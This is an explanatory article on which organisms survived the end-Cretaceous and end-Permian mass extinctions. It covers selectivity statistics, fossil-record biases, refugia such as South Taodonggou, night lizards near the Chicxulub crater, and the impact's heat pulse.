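# Which organisms survived past mass extinctions, why, and whether such refuges could shelter humans

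## The two extinctions and how survival is measured

A mass extinction is the loss of a large share of the world's species, across many unrelated groups, in a geologically short time. *Selectivity of mass extinctions* (Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues, 2023) counts at least five in the 600 million years that animals have existed. The best known is the end-Cretaceous extinction, 66 million years ago, which wiped out the dinosaurs other than birds. The worst is the end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago. Some lineages survived both. A lineage is a line of descent, and it survives if any breeding population does, however many individuals die. Biologists have proposed many reasons for survival: shelter, food that does not depend on daily sunlight, low energy needs, a broad diet, tolerance of heat, and luck. These reasons also matter to anyone asking whether a refuge could protect people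 from a global catastrophe, because there are few other cases to learn from.

### The end-Cretaceous extinction

An asteroid 10 to 15 kilometres across struck what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula and left the Chicxulub crater, about 200 kilometres wide. Roughly 75% of species died out. *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns* (Ying, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the losses at sea included all ammonites (shelled relatives of squid) and nearly all planktonic foraminifera, single-celled organisms with shells that drift in the water. Foraminifera living on the seabed fared much better.

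Debris from the impact gave off a heat pulse of infrared radiation as it fell back through the atmosphere. The heat may have set vegetation alight near the crater, and Hull, Bornemann and colleagues (2020) say in *On impact and volcanism across the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* that it may have been deadly many thousands of kilometres away. Over the following days to years, nitrogen and sulfur vapours turned to acid and fell as rain. Meanwhile, dust, soot and sulfur blocked sunlight, and the impact winter began.

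The main evidence for the darkness is a climate simulation in *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust* (Senel, Kaskes and colleagues, 2023), which used dust grain sizes from a rock section in North Dakota. In the simulation, photosynthesis stopped for almost two years. Senel told Discover Magazine (*Did a dust plume kill the dinosaurs*) that dust alone accounted for nearly 620 days of global shutdown, while soot and sulfur each had weaker or more regional effects lasting less than six months.

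It is less certain how cold it got. Senel and colleagues found a drop in average surface temperature of up to 15 °C. Brugger, Feulner and Petri (2017), in *Baby, it's cold outside*, modelled sulfur without dust and found a drop of at least 26 °C, with land in the tropics averaging −22 °C in the coldest year. The sea surface in the same simulation averaged about 6 °C, so the ocean was much milder than the land, though the model may exaggerate the difference.

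Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, measured sulfur in boundary rocks and estimated that the impact released about 67 billion tonnes of it, a fifth of the 325 billion in the latest impact simulation. They infer a milder winter. This is a fair objection to climate models that used the larger figure, including Senel's. It affects the result of Brugger and colleagues less, because they assumed 100 billion tonnes, which is within the new range of uncertainty. They also point out that the effect on sunlight stops growing above about 30 billion tonnes.

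| Effect of the impact | How long it lasted | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pulse and fireball | Minutes to days | Earlier work reviewed by Hull and colleagues |
| Too dark for photosynthesis | Almost 2 years | Model by Senel and colleagues |
| Global average below freezing | 3 to 16 years | Model by Brugger and colleagues |
| Fine dust in the air | About 15 years | Model by Senel and colleagues |
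| Sea surface colder than before | About 30 years | Model by Ying and colleagues |
| Warming from released carbon dioxide | Tens of thousands of years | Earlier work reviewed by Rodiouchkina and colleagues |
| Disturbed marine carbon cycle | About 1.8 million years | Recovery time assumed by Hull and colleagues |

The figures for darkness and cold come from models because rocks rarely show changes that brief. Mud settles slowly on the deep seafloor and burrowing animals stir it, so most chemical records there average conditions over several thousand years.

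Within several hundred thousand years of the impact, volcanic eruptions also buried much of India under lava, forming the Deccan Traps. In *Spatio-temporal volume recalibration shows Deccan volcanism caused Terminal Cretaceous Mass Extinction*, Kale, Upasani and colleagues (2025) attribute the extinction to these eruptions. They base this on a new estimate of about 1.5 million cubic kilometres of lava in under 700,000 years, three times the volume that Hull and colleagues cite. Geologists also disagree about when most of the lava erupted. In 2019 Sprain, Renne and colleagues placed about 75% of it after the extinction.

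Lava may be the wrong thing to measure, though, because gases do most of the harm to climate and a volcanic province can release much of its gas before most of its lava. Hull and colleagues compared temperature records from around the world with five simulated schedules of gas release. The two that fitted best had most of the gas, or half of it, released before the impact. The records show that the climate warmed by about 2 °C and cooled again before the asteroid hit. *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event* (O'Connor, Jerrett and colleagues, 2024) reports a cold spell on land, detected in fossil peat from North Dakota and Colorado. Temperatures fell by 2 to 5 °C, starting about 30,000 years before the extinction, and the cold lasted 10,000 years at most. At the North Dakota site, 15 of the 17 types of flowering plant present before the cold spell were still there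 at the boundary or after it. These findings are good evidence that the eruptions were not the main cause of the extinction, although they could still have weakened some ecosystems beforehand or slowed their recovery.

### The end-Permian extinction

Searches for evidence of an asteroid impact at the end of the Permian have found very little, and one supposed chemical trace could not be reproduced (Algeo and Shen, 2023, *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*). Most geologists attribute this extinction to greenhouse gases from the Siberian Traps, another vast volcanic province, whose magma may also have released carbon by heating the surrounding rocks. *Limited long-term cooling effects of Pangaean flood basalt weathering* estimates that the rate and scale of the carbon release were nearly ten times those of later volcanic provinces in the age of the dinosaurs. In the study's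 high-emission scenario, carbon dioxide reached 10,000 parts per million, more than twenty times today's level. The climate warmed, and the sea lost oxygen and grew more acidic.

*Early Triassic super-greenhouse climate driven by vegetation collapse* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts the end-Permian losses at 81–94% of marine invertebrate species and 89% of the genera of land tetrapods, the four-limbed vertebrates. These figures can't be compared directly with the 75% for the end-Cretaceous. A genus survives if one of its species does, so losing 89% of genera usually means losing a larger share of species.

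The extinction came in two pulses about 60,000 years apart, according to the 2018 review *Hyperthermal-driven mass extinctions*, which puts marine losses as high as 96%. Rock weathering and the burial of plant matter should have brought carbon dioxide back down within roughly 100,000 years of the eruptions, but extreme heat persisted for about five million years. Some communities recovered before the heat ended. In *Rapid riparian ecosystem recovery in low-latitudinal North China*, Guo, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that riverside communities had re-established about two million years after the extinction.

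An animal might in principle wait out two years of darkness, but the end-Permian heat lasted five million years, so the survivors had to feed and breed in the changed world.

### Selectivity and the odds ratio

The share of species lost shows how severe an extinction was, but not which kinds died. Selectivity is how much a trait, such as size or habitat, changed a group's odds of surviving. A catastrophe that killed three in four species at random would be severe but not selective.

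The odds ratio is a common measure. Suppose 200 species lived in a region before an extinction, and half of them burrowed.

| | Survived | Died | Odds of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrowing species | 40 | 60 | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 |
| Other species | 10 | 90 | 10 ÷ 90 = 0.11 |

The odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 0.11, or 6. A ratio of 1 would mean that burrowers and other species survived equally well, and a ratio below 1 that burrowers did worse. A burrower's odds of surviving are six times as high as another species' odds, but its chance of surviving is four times as high, at 40% against 10%. Some studies use the odds of extinction instead, which turns the ratio for the same data into one sixth.

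Xu and colleagues report that 86% of fossil plant species disappeared at low and middle latitudes at the end of the Permian, compared with 66% at high latitudes. The odds of survival were therefore 14 to 86 at low and middle latitudes and 34 to 66 at high latitudes, about three times as high.

When there are few fossils, a single find can change the odds ratio a lot. If the invented region had held only 20 species, with 4 of 10 burrowers and 1 of 10 non-burrowers surviving, the odds ratio would again be 6. A fossil showing that one more non-burrower survived would cut it to 2.7.

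### From patterns of survival to causes of death

Payne and colleagues call selectivity "our most direct evidence" of how the killing worked. Algeo and Shen help explain why by distinguishing an extinction's ultimate cause, the trigger, from its proximate causes, the changes that kill. They compare this to a person who catches Covid, the ultimate cause, and dies of congested lungs, the proximate cause. A geologist can infer the trigger from a crater, but not whether the animals burned, froze or starved. If burning, cold and starvation would each kill different kinds of animal, the list of the dead can help decide between them.

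The pattern of survival sometimes points to the cause of an extinction. Sea urchins suffered more near the Chicxulub crater than far from it, as expected if the impact was the cause. The end-Permian extinction fell hardest on marine animals with heavy shells and simple respiratory and circulatory systems. Such animals cope badly with water high in carbon dioxide, which poisons them and can dissolve their shells. At the end of the Cretaceous, however, the groups that should have been most vulnerable to acidic water were more likely to survive. Acidification therefore seems a more likely cause of the earlier extinction than of the later one.

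Even this comparison is weaker than it looks. Animals with simple circulation also cope poorly with warm, low-oxygen water, so the end-Permian pattern fits several causes of death, all produced by the same volcanoes. Payne and colleagues also cite work showing that many intervals without a mass extinction have much the same selectivity once researchers separate seabed animals from swimmers and drifters.

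The harder problem is that traits are correlated. Suppose that in the invented region, 80 of the 100 burrowing species were small, compared with only 20 of the others. Suppose also that half of all small species survived and no large ones did. Then 40 burrowers and 10 other species would have survived, exactly as in the table, giving an odds ratio of 6. But burrowing would have had no effect, because small species were equally likely to survive whether or not they burrowed. Someone who recorded habitat but not size would have credited burrowing for the difference.

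Real traits are correlated in this way. Body size is related to how much oxygen and food an animal needs and to its place in the food chain, so Payne and colleagues conclude that a size bias alone cannot identify what killed the animals. The bias also varies between groups. The end-Cretaceous extinction preferentially removed larger fish, lizards and snakes but showed no size bias among clams or snails. Palaeontologists can estimate the effects of several traits at once with logistic regression, a statistical method that gives an odds ratio for each trait while holding the others fixed. However, the method needs enough exceptions, and it cannot separate the effect of burrowing from that of small size if nearly every burrower in the fossil record is small.

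A species that can survive the cold may still starve because its prey cannot. Payne and colleagues regard distinguishing such secondary extinctions from direct ones as an unsolved problem.

A simulation can avoid some of these problems because a modeller can change one thing at a time. Ying and colleagues ran their model of end-Cretaceous plankton with the darkness but without the cold, and most of the extinction still happened. With the cold but normal light, most types of plankton survived outside the high latitudes. This separates two stresses that occurred together in nature, but only for plankton and only to the extent that the model represents their biology accurately. The model omits, for instance, any direct effect of acidic water on them.

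### What the fossil record leaves out

Fossils are rare, and the gaps between them can make a sudden extinction look gradual. If ten species die on the same day, a common one that left a fossil in every ten centimetres of rock will have its last fossil just under the extinction layer. The last fossil of a scarce one that left a fossil in every ten metres will lie lower, perhaps by several metres. A geologist working up the cliff will therefore see the species disappear one after another, as if in a long decline. Palaeontologists call this the Signor–Lipps effect, after Philip Signor and Jere Lipps, who described it in 1982. A missing layer of rock has the opposite effect, making a slow decline look sudden.

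Because of the same gaps in the fossil record, a group can seem to vanish at an extinction and reappear much later, sometimes after millions of years. Such groups, called Lazarus taxa, were alive all along, but in numbers too small or in places with too little sediment to leave any trace that people have found. This makes refuges hard to study, because small populations in small areas are the least likely to appear in the fossil record.

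Geography also biases the record, because much of the detailed land evidence for the end-Cretaceous extinction comes from western North America. The peat studied by O'Connor and colleagues and the dust section used by Senel's team are both from there, and all five land sites used for the new sulfur estimate are in North America, within about 4,300 kilometres of the crater. A 2026 study of fossil ferns, *Application of a novel schema for describing fossil fern foliage*, draws on three basins in the same region, with 19 localities from before the boundary and 83 from after it. Of its 33 kinds of fern, 13 appear only in the younger rocks. Some may be true newcomers, but a rare fern that lived through the whole period could easily have been missed in the older rocks, since the younger ones have more than four times as many localities. If harm on land faded with distance from the crater, as it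 seems to have done for sea urchins, the North American record may also make the extinction look worse than it was in more distant places such as Australia.

Plants and insects may seem to disappear at the end-Permian because their remains were not preserved. *Evolution of Insect Pollination Before Angiosperms and Lessons for Modern Ecosystems* acknowledges that poor preservation may be partly responsible for the apparent drop in insect diversity after the extinction. Xu and colleagues checked the plant record for distortions. River and delta sediments, which normally preserve leaves, continued across the boundary in many regions, although coal did not, and some hot, badly hit areas of South China still yielded a few hardy species. They also merged records in which botanists had given separate names to the leaves, seeds and roots of one plant, which removed about 20% of the supposed species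 in South China just before the extinction. The loss of vegetation was still evident after these checks.

The last difficulty is that researchers already know which animals survived when they try to explain why. Crocodilians outlasted the dinosaurs, and they live in water, eat many kinds of prey, burn little energy and can go months without a meal, so any of these traits could plausibly explain their survival. To test one of these explanations, researchers also have to look for animals that had the trait and died out, and for survivors that lacked it. Explanations are also subject to fashion. Algeo and Shen describe a "bandwagon effect" after 1980, when the evidence for the end-Cretaceous asteroid led researchers to blame asteroids for all five of the largest extinctions; researchers later blamed volcanic eruptions in the same way.

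For the end-Permian ocean, modellers combined a simulated climate with the oxygen needs of living animals and calculated that extinction should have been most severe at high latitudes. The fossils show the same pattern. The modellers used the fossil record to set one number in the model, the amount of habitat a species can lose before it dies out, so the overall death toll was not an independent test. The pattern by latitude was a much better test because the fossils could have contradicted it.

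## What makes a place a refugium

Some species survive an extinction because of where they live. A refugium is a natural place where a population survives conditions that kill its species elsewhere, and from which it can later spread. Biologists first used the word for the ice ages, when many plants and animals of temperate Europe died out in the north but survived in Spain, Italy and the Balkans. Keppel, Van Niel and colleagues (2012), in *Refugia*, define refugia as habitats that living things "retreat to, persist in and can potentially expand from" as the environment changes. They use the word only for places that provide protection for thousands of years, and call a place that provides it for minutes to decades a refuge. This distinction is hard to apply to mass extinctions, because the same place may have had to protect its inhabitants from hours of heat and then years of cold.

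*Refugia revisited* (Stewart, Lister and colleagues, 2009) defines a refugium more narrowly, as the region a species occupies when its range is smallest during a cycle of ice age and warm period. By this definition Arctic foxes and reindeer are in refugia today, because they ranged much more widely in the last ice age. A species that has always had a small range is not in a refugium, and neither is a stranded population that soon dies out. Whether a place is a refugium also depends on the species, since a valley where a beetle survives may not support deer.

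The word "retreat" can mislead because it implies that populations move into a refugium. Pollen records show that many tree populations in northern Europe died out when the last ice age began. Ancient DNA shows that Arctic foxes living farther south at the end of that ice age left no descendants among today's foxes. In both cases, the populations outside the refugium seem to have died where they were, and the survivors came from those already inside. Stewart and colleagues caution that researchers have checked this in only a few species. If the pattern holds more widely, most populations that survive in a refugium already lived there, and few others reach it in time.

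### Traits, resting stages and luck

A species can also survive without a refugium if its own traits protect it. Lycophytes, which include today's clubmosses, came to dominate many landscapes after the end-Permian extinction. The University of Leeds' *How primitive plants evolved to survive Earth’s most catastrophic extinction event* attributes their survival to an unusual form of photosynthesis suited to heat and drought. Plants with this ability could live on exposed ground where others died.

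Other species survive in a resting stage. Seeds and spores can remain viable for decades, and the palaeobotanist Josefina Bodnar told Live Science (*Refuge from the worst mass extinction in Earth's history discovered fossilized*) that roots and underground stems can survive for perhaps hundreds of years. These periods are more than long enough to outlast the darkness after the Chicxulub impact, but far too short to outlast the end-Permian heat.

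When an extinction kills most populations, a few may survive by luck, for reasons unrelated to their habitat or biology. One way to distinguish luck from the effect of a refugium is to check which other species survived nearby. A real refugium should shelter several unrelated species with similar needs, whereas lucky survivors should be scattered. A species protected by a trait should survive in many different places. These tests are rough because the explanations can combine. For example, a drought-resistant seed is more likely to survive in a damp valley.

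### Five conditions

A refugium has to weaken whatever is killing the species elsewhere. Local terrain can do this by keeping a place cooler than its surroundings. Keppel and colleagues cite a difference of 12 °C between north-facing and south-facing slopes in gentle British countryside, and cold air also sinks and collects in hollows. But a cooler place can still become too hot if it warms as fast as its surroundings. Suppose a plant dies above 35 °C, and summers reach 33 °C on a plain and 28 °C in a nearby valley. If both warm by 10 °C, the valley reaches 38 °C and the plant dies in both places. If pooled cold air limits the valley's warming to 5 °C, the valley reaches only 33 °C and the plant survives there. Ecologists use the term "decoupling" for this partial independence from the regional climate. Decoupling has to reduce the particular stress that is killing the species, since a cool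 valley does not help a plant that is dying of drought.

The place must also supply food and water. An animal that tolerates the local climate will still starve if its prey or food plants cannot live there. Stewart and colleagues point out that a small stand of deciduous trees in northern Europe during an ice age would probably have lacked most of the animals found in deciduous forests today.

A refugium must hold enough individuals for a population to keep breeding. Small populations can die out through inbreeding or a chance run of deaths, and the risk accumulates over time. Stewart and colleagues therefore suggest that each species has a minimum refugium size, which increases with the length of confinement. Large animals need more space, and predators of any size are at a disadvantage because a given area supports fewer of them than of their prey.

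A refugium has to last longer than the stress. Recent ice ages lasted up to 100,000 years and the warm periods between them only 10,000 to 15,000. A mountain that keeps a cold-adapted species alive through a warm period might therefore be too small to keep a temperate species alive through an ice age.

Finally, conditions outside the refugium must become tolerable again in places the species can reach. Otherwise, its last population dies in the refugium. Slow-moving species probably ran out of time to spread during brief mild spells in the ice ages. Keppel and colleagues acknowledge that their concept comes from climates that swung back and forth, and that today's warming may not reverse in the same way.

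### South Taodonggou

The most detailed case for a land refugium at the end of the Permian comes from South Taodonggou, now a desert outcrop in Xinjiang, north-western China. At the time, the site lay among lakes and rivers at about 45°N on the supercontinent Pangaea. *Refugium amidst ruins* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces its vegetation through rocks that record about 430,000 years spanning the extinction.

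The site does best on food and water. Just before the extinction and at its onset, pollen from conifers and seed ferns (extinct seed plants with fern-like leaves) made up 71–93% of the spores and pollen. The same beds contain 39 fossil trunks, 37 of them conifers. They stand upright with roots in the fossil soil, so the trees grew there rather than washing in from elsewhere. In higher beds, laid down after the extinction, the team found one more upright conifer, conifer roots, and 30 small horsetail stems, along with *Lystrosaurus*, a plant-eating relative of mammals, and a chroniosuchian, a meat-eater. Peng and colleagues estimate that this food chain was in place within 75,000 years of the extinction, compared with about two million years for the riverside communities that Guo and colleagues studied.

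The number of plant species that kept breeding there is harder to establish. The one later sample counted lacks 55% of the spore and pollen species found before the extinction and at its onset. Peng and colleagues looked for the missing species in Triassic rocks elsewhere and concluded that only 39% of them had gone extinct. That is about 21% of all the earlier species, the figure given in NIGPAS's *Discovery of a Terrestrial "Noah's Ark" During the End-Permian Mass Extinction* (2025), a statement from the Nanjing institute that led the work. But a species that vanished from South Taodonggou and reappeared elsewhere may have survived elsewhere rather than at the site. In the site's own record, 45% of the species persist. That could be an underestimate, because the later sample yielded only 140 grains, compared with more than 4,000 from the 14 earlier samples, and a small count misses rare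 species.

The refugium did not save every animal that lived there. *Turfanodon*, a plant-eater present before the extinction, died out. *Lystrosaurus* may have arrived only after the extinction, and Peng and colleagues describe an influx of surviving animals drawn by the vegetation. Those animals must have survived the worst of the extinction somewhere else.

The evidence that the forest outlasted the stress depends on the dating. The dates come from seven layers of volcanic ash in South Taodonggou and nearby outcrops. The ash contains zircon crystals, in which uranium decays to lead at a known rate, so each layer can be dated to within roughly 10,000 years. A statistical model estimates the ages of the rocks between the layers, with an uncertainty of at least 160,000 years in either direction. That is longer than both the 75,000 years claimed for the recovery and the roughly 60,000 years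 that the marine extinction lasted. The order of the fossils is certain, but some trees that seem to have grown during the extinction could have grown before it.

Other evidence suggests that the vegetation did continue. *The Taphonomic Character, Occurrence, and Persistence of Upper Permian–Lower Triassic Plant Assemblages* (Gastaldo and colleagues, 2023) reports that plant debris in rocks from the same mountains is similar throughout, with no sign of a collapse followed by a long recovery.

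Peng and colleagues think steady moisture protected the plants. They found no evidence of the severe drought or downpours that extreme global warming brings to different regions. The chemistry of fossil soils 2.5 kilometres away suggests about 1,000 millimetres of rain a year before the extinction. Lime-rich soils indicate dry seasons from the start of the extinction, and wetter conditions seem to have returned by its end. NIGPAS puts rainfall at about 1,000 millimetres a year throughout, but the paper's evidence suggests it varied more.

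This explanation has two problems. First, part of the evidence for moisture is the plants themselves, because lycophytes and ferns need liquid water to reproduce. It would be circular to infer a damp climate from the plants and then use that climate to explain their survival. Second, although the soils are independent evidence, the same lime-rich soils appear at Dalongkou, about 80 kilometres to the north, where the vegetation changed differently. Mild drying affected both sites, so something else must account for the contrast. One guess is that South Taodonggou had more groundwater or a more reliable river.

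Peng and colleagues propose that the basin was one of the sources from which land life spread in the Triassic, but they do not trace any particular species spreading from it.

### Did land plants have a mass extinction?

South Taodonggou is remarkable only if plants were dying in most other places. *No mass extinction for land plants at the Permian–Triassic transition* (Nowak, Schneebeli-Hermann and Kustatscher, 2019) argues that there is no good evidence of a global mass extinction of plants. The paper compiles about 8,300 records of large plant fossils, such as leaves and wood, and 34,000 records of spores and pollen. Only 19% of the large-fossil genera and 17% of the spore and pollen genera died out at the end of the Permian.

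More than half of the species known from large fossils disappear. Nowak and colleagues blame much of this on poor sampling. The first stage of the Triassic lasted only about 700,000 years, compared with two to five million for most of the other stages they studied, and it has the fewest records. Those records include more genera than named species, which shows how incomplete they are, since every genus contains at least one species. Large fossils of conifers and their relatives also become less diverse across the boundary, but the pollen of these plants does not.

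*Extended data for “The geological history of plant mass extinction and terrestrial ecosystem collapse”* contains the main counter-arguments. Diversity is a poor measure of extinction because it can stay level if new species replace extinct ones. In Nowak's own data, genera of large fossils died out at more than 2.5 times the average rate of the other stages, although nobody has corrected that figure for uneven sampling. One type of pollen can come from a large group of plants, so many species can disappear without any change in the pollen. After forests die, erosion can wash old pollen into younger rocks, and more of the pollen that settles has blown in from far away.

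Peng and colleagues checked their pollen for signs of reworking. It was all the same colour, which suggests that none of it came from older, more deeply buried rock, and the upright trunks confirm that conifers grew nearby. They could not rule out that a pollen type persisting at South Taodonggou came from different plants before and after the extinction.

Fossil leaves can also lead researchers to undercount extinctions. *Convergent evolution in the late Permian megaphyllous leaves of the Noeggerathiales progymnosperm* found that South China fossils previously assigned to one species belong to at least five, which raises the number of species lost. Xu and colleagues lowered the number by merging duplicate names.

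The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Most species could have died out even if only 19% of genera did. A genus can also survive in a few small areas while its forests die everywhere else, and Nowak and colleagues themselves suggest that small refugia could be missing from the fossil record. Plants that had dominated whole regions did disappear, including the *Glossopteris* trees of the southern continents and the *Gigantopteris* vegetation of South China. Australia's forests eventually looked much as they had before, but UConn Today's *Plants Struggled for Millions of Years After the World's Worst Climate Catastrophe* reports that their species were completely different.

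But fossils from Jordan show that several plant groups once thought to have appeared in the Triassic were already alive in the Permian and survived the extinction, as Science News' *More plants survived the world's greatest mass extinction than thought* reports. Bodnar told Live Science that plants in Argentina and Africa also changed gradually. South Taodonggou was therefore probably one of several areas, many far from the equator, where vegetation survived a crisis that destroyed it elsewhere.

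The oldest samples at South Taodonggou may not show the vegetation as it was before the crisis. UC Davis' *How Earth's Greatest Extinction Really Happened* describes a series of regional collapses on land at different times, and Xu and colleagues date the start of the land crisis to about 750,000 years before the end of the Permian. The oldest samples date from only about 200,000 years before the end of the Permian, and they already contain many of the lycophyte spores that elsewhere mark vegetation recovering from disaster. Peng and colleagues conclude that these spores are a less reliable marker than geologists had assumed. The crisis may instead have already reached the basin, in which case comparing later plants with those in the oldest samples would understate the damage.

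### *Kombuisia* in Antarctica

There is less evidence for animal refugia at the end of the Permian. *Kombuisia antarctica*, known from fossils found in Antarctica, was a plant-eating distant relative of mammals about the size of a small house cat. Antarctica had no ice sheet then and lay a little farther from the pole than it does now, but it was cooler than the rest of Pangaea. The Register's *Proto-mammals survived ancient global warming in Antarctica* reported that Kenneth Angielczyk of the Field Museum and his colleagues proposed that this cooler climate let the animal survive.

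A fossil found in Antarctica cannot show where the animal's ancestors came from, so it does not establish the flight from the tropics that The Register describes. The Field Museum suggests only that some land animals may have survived by living in cooler places. Land life in general may have shifted towards the poles, but the Arctic fox evidence makes it at least as likely that *Kombuisia*'s ancestors already lived in Antarctica when the climate warmed.

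The proposal fits some of the five conditions. A cooler climate would have made the heat less severe, and a small plant-eater could have maintained a breeding population in a smaller area than a large one. Food may also have been more dependable, since high-latitude plants had about three times the odds of survival. But to show that Antarctica was a refugium, palaeontologists need evidence that the animal or its close relatives had lived in other places and died out there. Missing fossils are weak evidence of that, since its relatives elsewhere could be Lazarus taxa, alive but unrecorded. Palaeontologists also can't tell from a single species whether it survived because of the cool climate or its small body.

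### Night lizards near the crater

Night lizards seem to have survived near the Chicxulub impact, although distant refugia should have been safer if the harm faded with distance. These secretive lizards now live in North and Central America and Cuba. *Night lizards survived the Cretaceous–Palaeogene mass extinction near the asteroid impact* (Brownstein, Domínguez-Guerrero and colleagues, 2025) concludes that their ancestors were living around the Gulf of Mexico when the asteroid struck.

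The evidence is mainly genetic. The team compared seven genes and used fossils of known age to estimate when the lineages split. They estimated that the last common ancestor of living night lizards lived about 93 million years ago, with a 95% range of 74 to 111 million. Even the most recent date in that range is before the impact, so the lineage leading to today's Cuban night lizard had already split from the one leading to all the others, and at least two lineages must have survived. An earlier genetic study dated the common ancestor to 43 to 65 million years ago, which would require only one surviving lineage.

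The lizards' location is less certain than their age. Brownstein and colleagues inferred it from where the living species occur, supported by fossils. Because their method divided the map into regions as large as North America, it cannot determine whether the lizards were a few hundred or a few thousand kilometres from the crater. The results do make it unlikely that they survived on a distant continent and returned later. Since the heat pulse may have been deadly across the whole region, distance alone is a poor explanation for their survival.

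Living night lizards burn little energy at rest and keep to very specific hiding places, such as the space under a rotting yucca log. Low energy use would have helped them anywhere, while a hiding place could have been a small refugium if it kept out the heat and held enough insects or other food. Other features should have made survival harder. Many living species have tiny ranges, and Brownstein and colleagues estimate that the common ancestor produced only about two young at a time, so its population would have recovered slowly. The statistical range for that estimate runs from below zero to almost seven, so it is weak support for any argument about survival.

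Brownstein and colleagues call this a case of "chance survival". This is plausible because lizards and snakes suffered heavy losses overall, and when many lineages are at risk, a few will usually survive by luck. Two surviving lineages are harder to attribute to luck than one, but these were close relatives that probably lived in similar ways, so they are not independent cases. Shelter would be the more likely explanation if fossils from just above the impact layer included night lizards alongside unrelated animals that used the same kind of hiding place. At present, the lizards' low energy needs explain their survival about as well as shelter does.

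## Burrows, water and the heat of the first hours

On the day of the Chicxulub impact, a night lizard's most important advantage may have been that it was under a log, shielded from the sky. Robertson, McKenna and colleagues (2004), in *Survival in the first hours of the Cenozoic*, argue that the heat pulse killed exposed land vertebrates worldwide, and that every survivor was underground, in some other cavity or in water. They regard shelter as necessary but not sufficient, because an animal that escaped the heat still had to survive the impact winter.

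### From falling debris to a lethal sky

The impact vaporised rock and threw it above the atmosphere, where it condensed into spherules, droplets about the size of sand grains. These fell back at 7 to 8 kilometres per second. About 70 kilometres up, air resistance turned their motion into heat, and they glowed. The layer they left is 2 to 3 millimetres thick even at sites more than 7,000 kilometres from the crater. In 1990 the geophysicist Jay Melosh and his colleagues estimated that the debris released 130 to 500 million joules above every square metre of the Earth's surface.

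Some of that energy escaped to space. Melosh's team estimated that about 10 kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²) reached the ground for one to several hours, compared with 1.4 kW/m² from the sun directly overhead. It would have felt like lying under an oven grill. There was more than enough energy to sustain this, since an hour at 10 kW/m² delivers only 36 million joules per square metre.

Robertson and colleagues argue that nothing in the open could have survived the heat. The radiation came from the whole sky, so an animal at the foot of a long cliff would have escaped slightly less than half of it, and one in a gully or under a lone tree would have had little protection. Ordinary clouds would have evaporated. Air lets infrared through and would have warmed by only about 10 °C, so animals could have breathed safely while their skin burned. A turtle or crocodile could therefore have come up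 for air, as long as it went straight back down.

The last premise is that soil and water both block infrared. If so, the survivors should be animals that burrow, swim or hide in holes.

### Victims and survivors

Robertson and colleagues compare this prediction with the fossil record of land and freshwater vertebrates, most of it from western North America.

| Group | Outcome | Explanation they offer |
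|---|---|---|
| Dinosaurs other than birds | Died out | No sign that they burrowed or swam |
| Azhdarchid pterosaurs (flying reptiles) | Died out | No shelter |
| Archaic birds | Died out | Unknown |
| Modern birds | Some survived | Diving, marshes, burrows, tree holes |
| Mammals | Most North American marsupials died out; several groups survived | Survivors small and probably sheltered; losses unexplained |
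| Lizards | Some died out | Survivors in burrows or under rocks; losses unexplained |
| Crocodilians | One of six species in Montana died out | Survivors in water or burrows |
| Turtles | About 4 of 19 genera in Montana died out | Survivors in water or burrows |
| Amphibians | No known losses in western North America | Water or burrows |

The prediction works best for animals that clearly could or could not take shelter. Most turtles could stay underwater, while *Triceratops* was too big for a burrow. The prediction works less well for animals between these extremes. Robertson and colleagues list seven groups of victims and attribute the loss of only two, the dinosaurs and the pterosaurs, to a lack of shelter. They give the cause as unknown for the other five.

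They also say that the death of a small, sheltered animal does not count against their hypothesis, because it could have died later in the cold and dark. That is reasonable, but it means only an unsheltered survivor could refute the hypothesis. Behaviour rarely fossilises, so they rely mostly on the habits of living relatives to infer which animals sheltered, and almost any small animal has a relative that burrows.

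Birds are the hardest group to explain by shelter from the heat. The hesperornithiforms were expert divers, yet they died out. Relatives of today's pheasants and quail survived, although living pheasants and quail neither burrow nor swim. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest that later effects of the impact killed the divers, but they have no explanation for why the relatives of pheasants and quail survived.

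### How strong was the heat pulse?

The estimate of 10 kW/m² does not allow for shielding by debris that had already entered the atmosphere. Goldin (2008), in a doctoral thesis supervised by Melosh, simulated the spherules' descent and found that they slowed sharply and gathered in a band about 70 kilometres up. As this band thickened, it blocked more of the heat from debris arriving above it. In the simulation, the pulse at the ground peaked at 6 kW/m² and stayed above normal sunlight for only about 25 minutes. Goldin and Melosh published this objection in 2009. Goldin concluded that the shielding might have prevented global wildfires, but harm to living things was still likely.

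The pulse also varied from place to place. In *K-Pg Wildfires*, Morgan, Artemieva and colleagues (2013) simulated an asteroid striking at an angle, with the debris heating the ground beneath the point where it entered the atmosphere. Earlier models had assumed that debris entered close to where it finally landed. The heat was most intense near the crater in the direction the asteroid was travelling, and weaker but longer-lasting farther away. In the direction the asteroid had come from, too little debris arrived to ignite even the driest plants.

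The Conversation, drawing on this line of research, puts the heat at about 50 kW/m² for a minute and a half near the impact, and up to 20 kW/m² for as long as seven and a half minutes farther away. It says the higher figure is 20 times what a person can tolerate, which puts the limit at about 2.5 kW/m². By that standard, even Goldin's weaker pulse would have endangered an exposed animal.

Dinosaurs lived on every continent, so heat could have exterminated them only if it was lethal almost everywhere. SpaceNews' *Global wildfires ignited by high-velocity debris from the catastrophic* reports an earlier model by David Kring and Daniel Durda in which northern Asia, Europe, Antarctica and possibly much of Australia escaped the fires. Robertson and colleagues reply that the heat in that model would still have killed unsheltered animals where it did not start fires. They concede that distant regions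 might have avoided the worst if the lower estimates of the impact's effects are right, and that few people have searched for spherules on the southern continents.

A 2026 study led by Brandon Johnson of Purdue University, with Robertson among its authors, revives the case for extreme heat. It adds the fine dust that Senel and colleagues used in their model of the impact winter. According to AGU's *Chicxulub impact dust set the dinosaurs’ world on fire* (2026), rock vapour that never condensed into spherules formed a blanket of dust that sent heat back down instead of letting it escape to space. This made the heat at the ground 3.5 times as intense as it would have been with spherules alone. Goldin had already suggested in 2008 that very fine dust might act as a hot, opaque cap.

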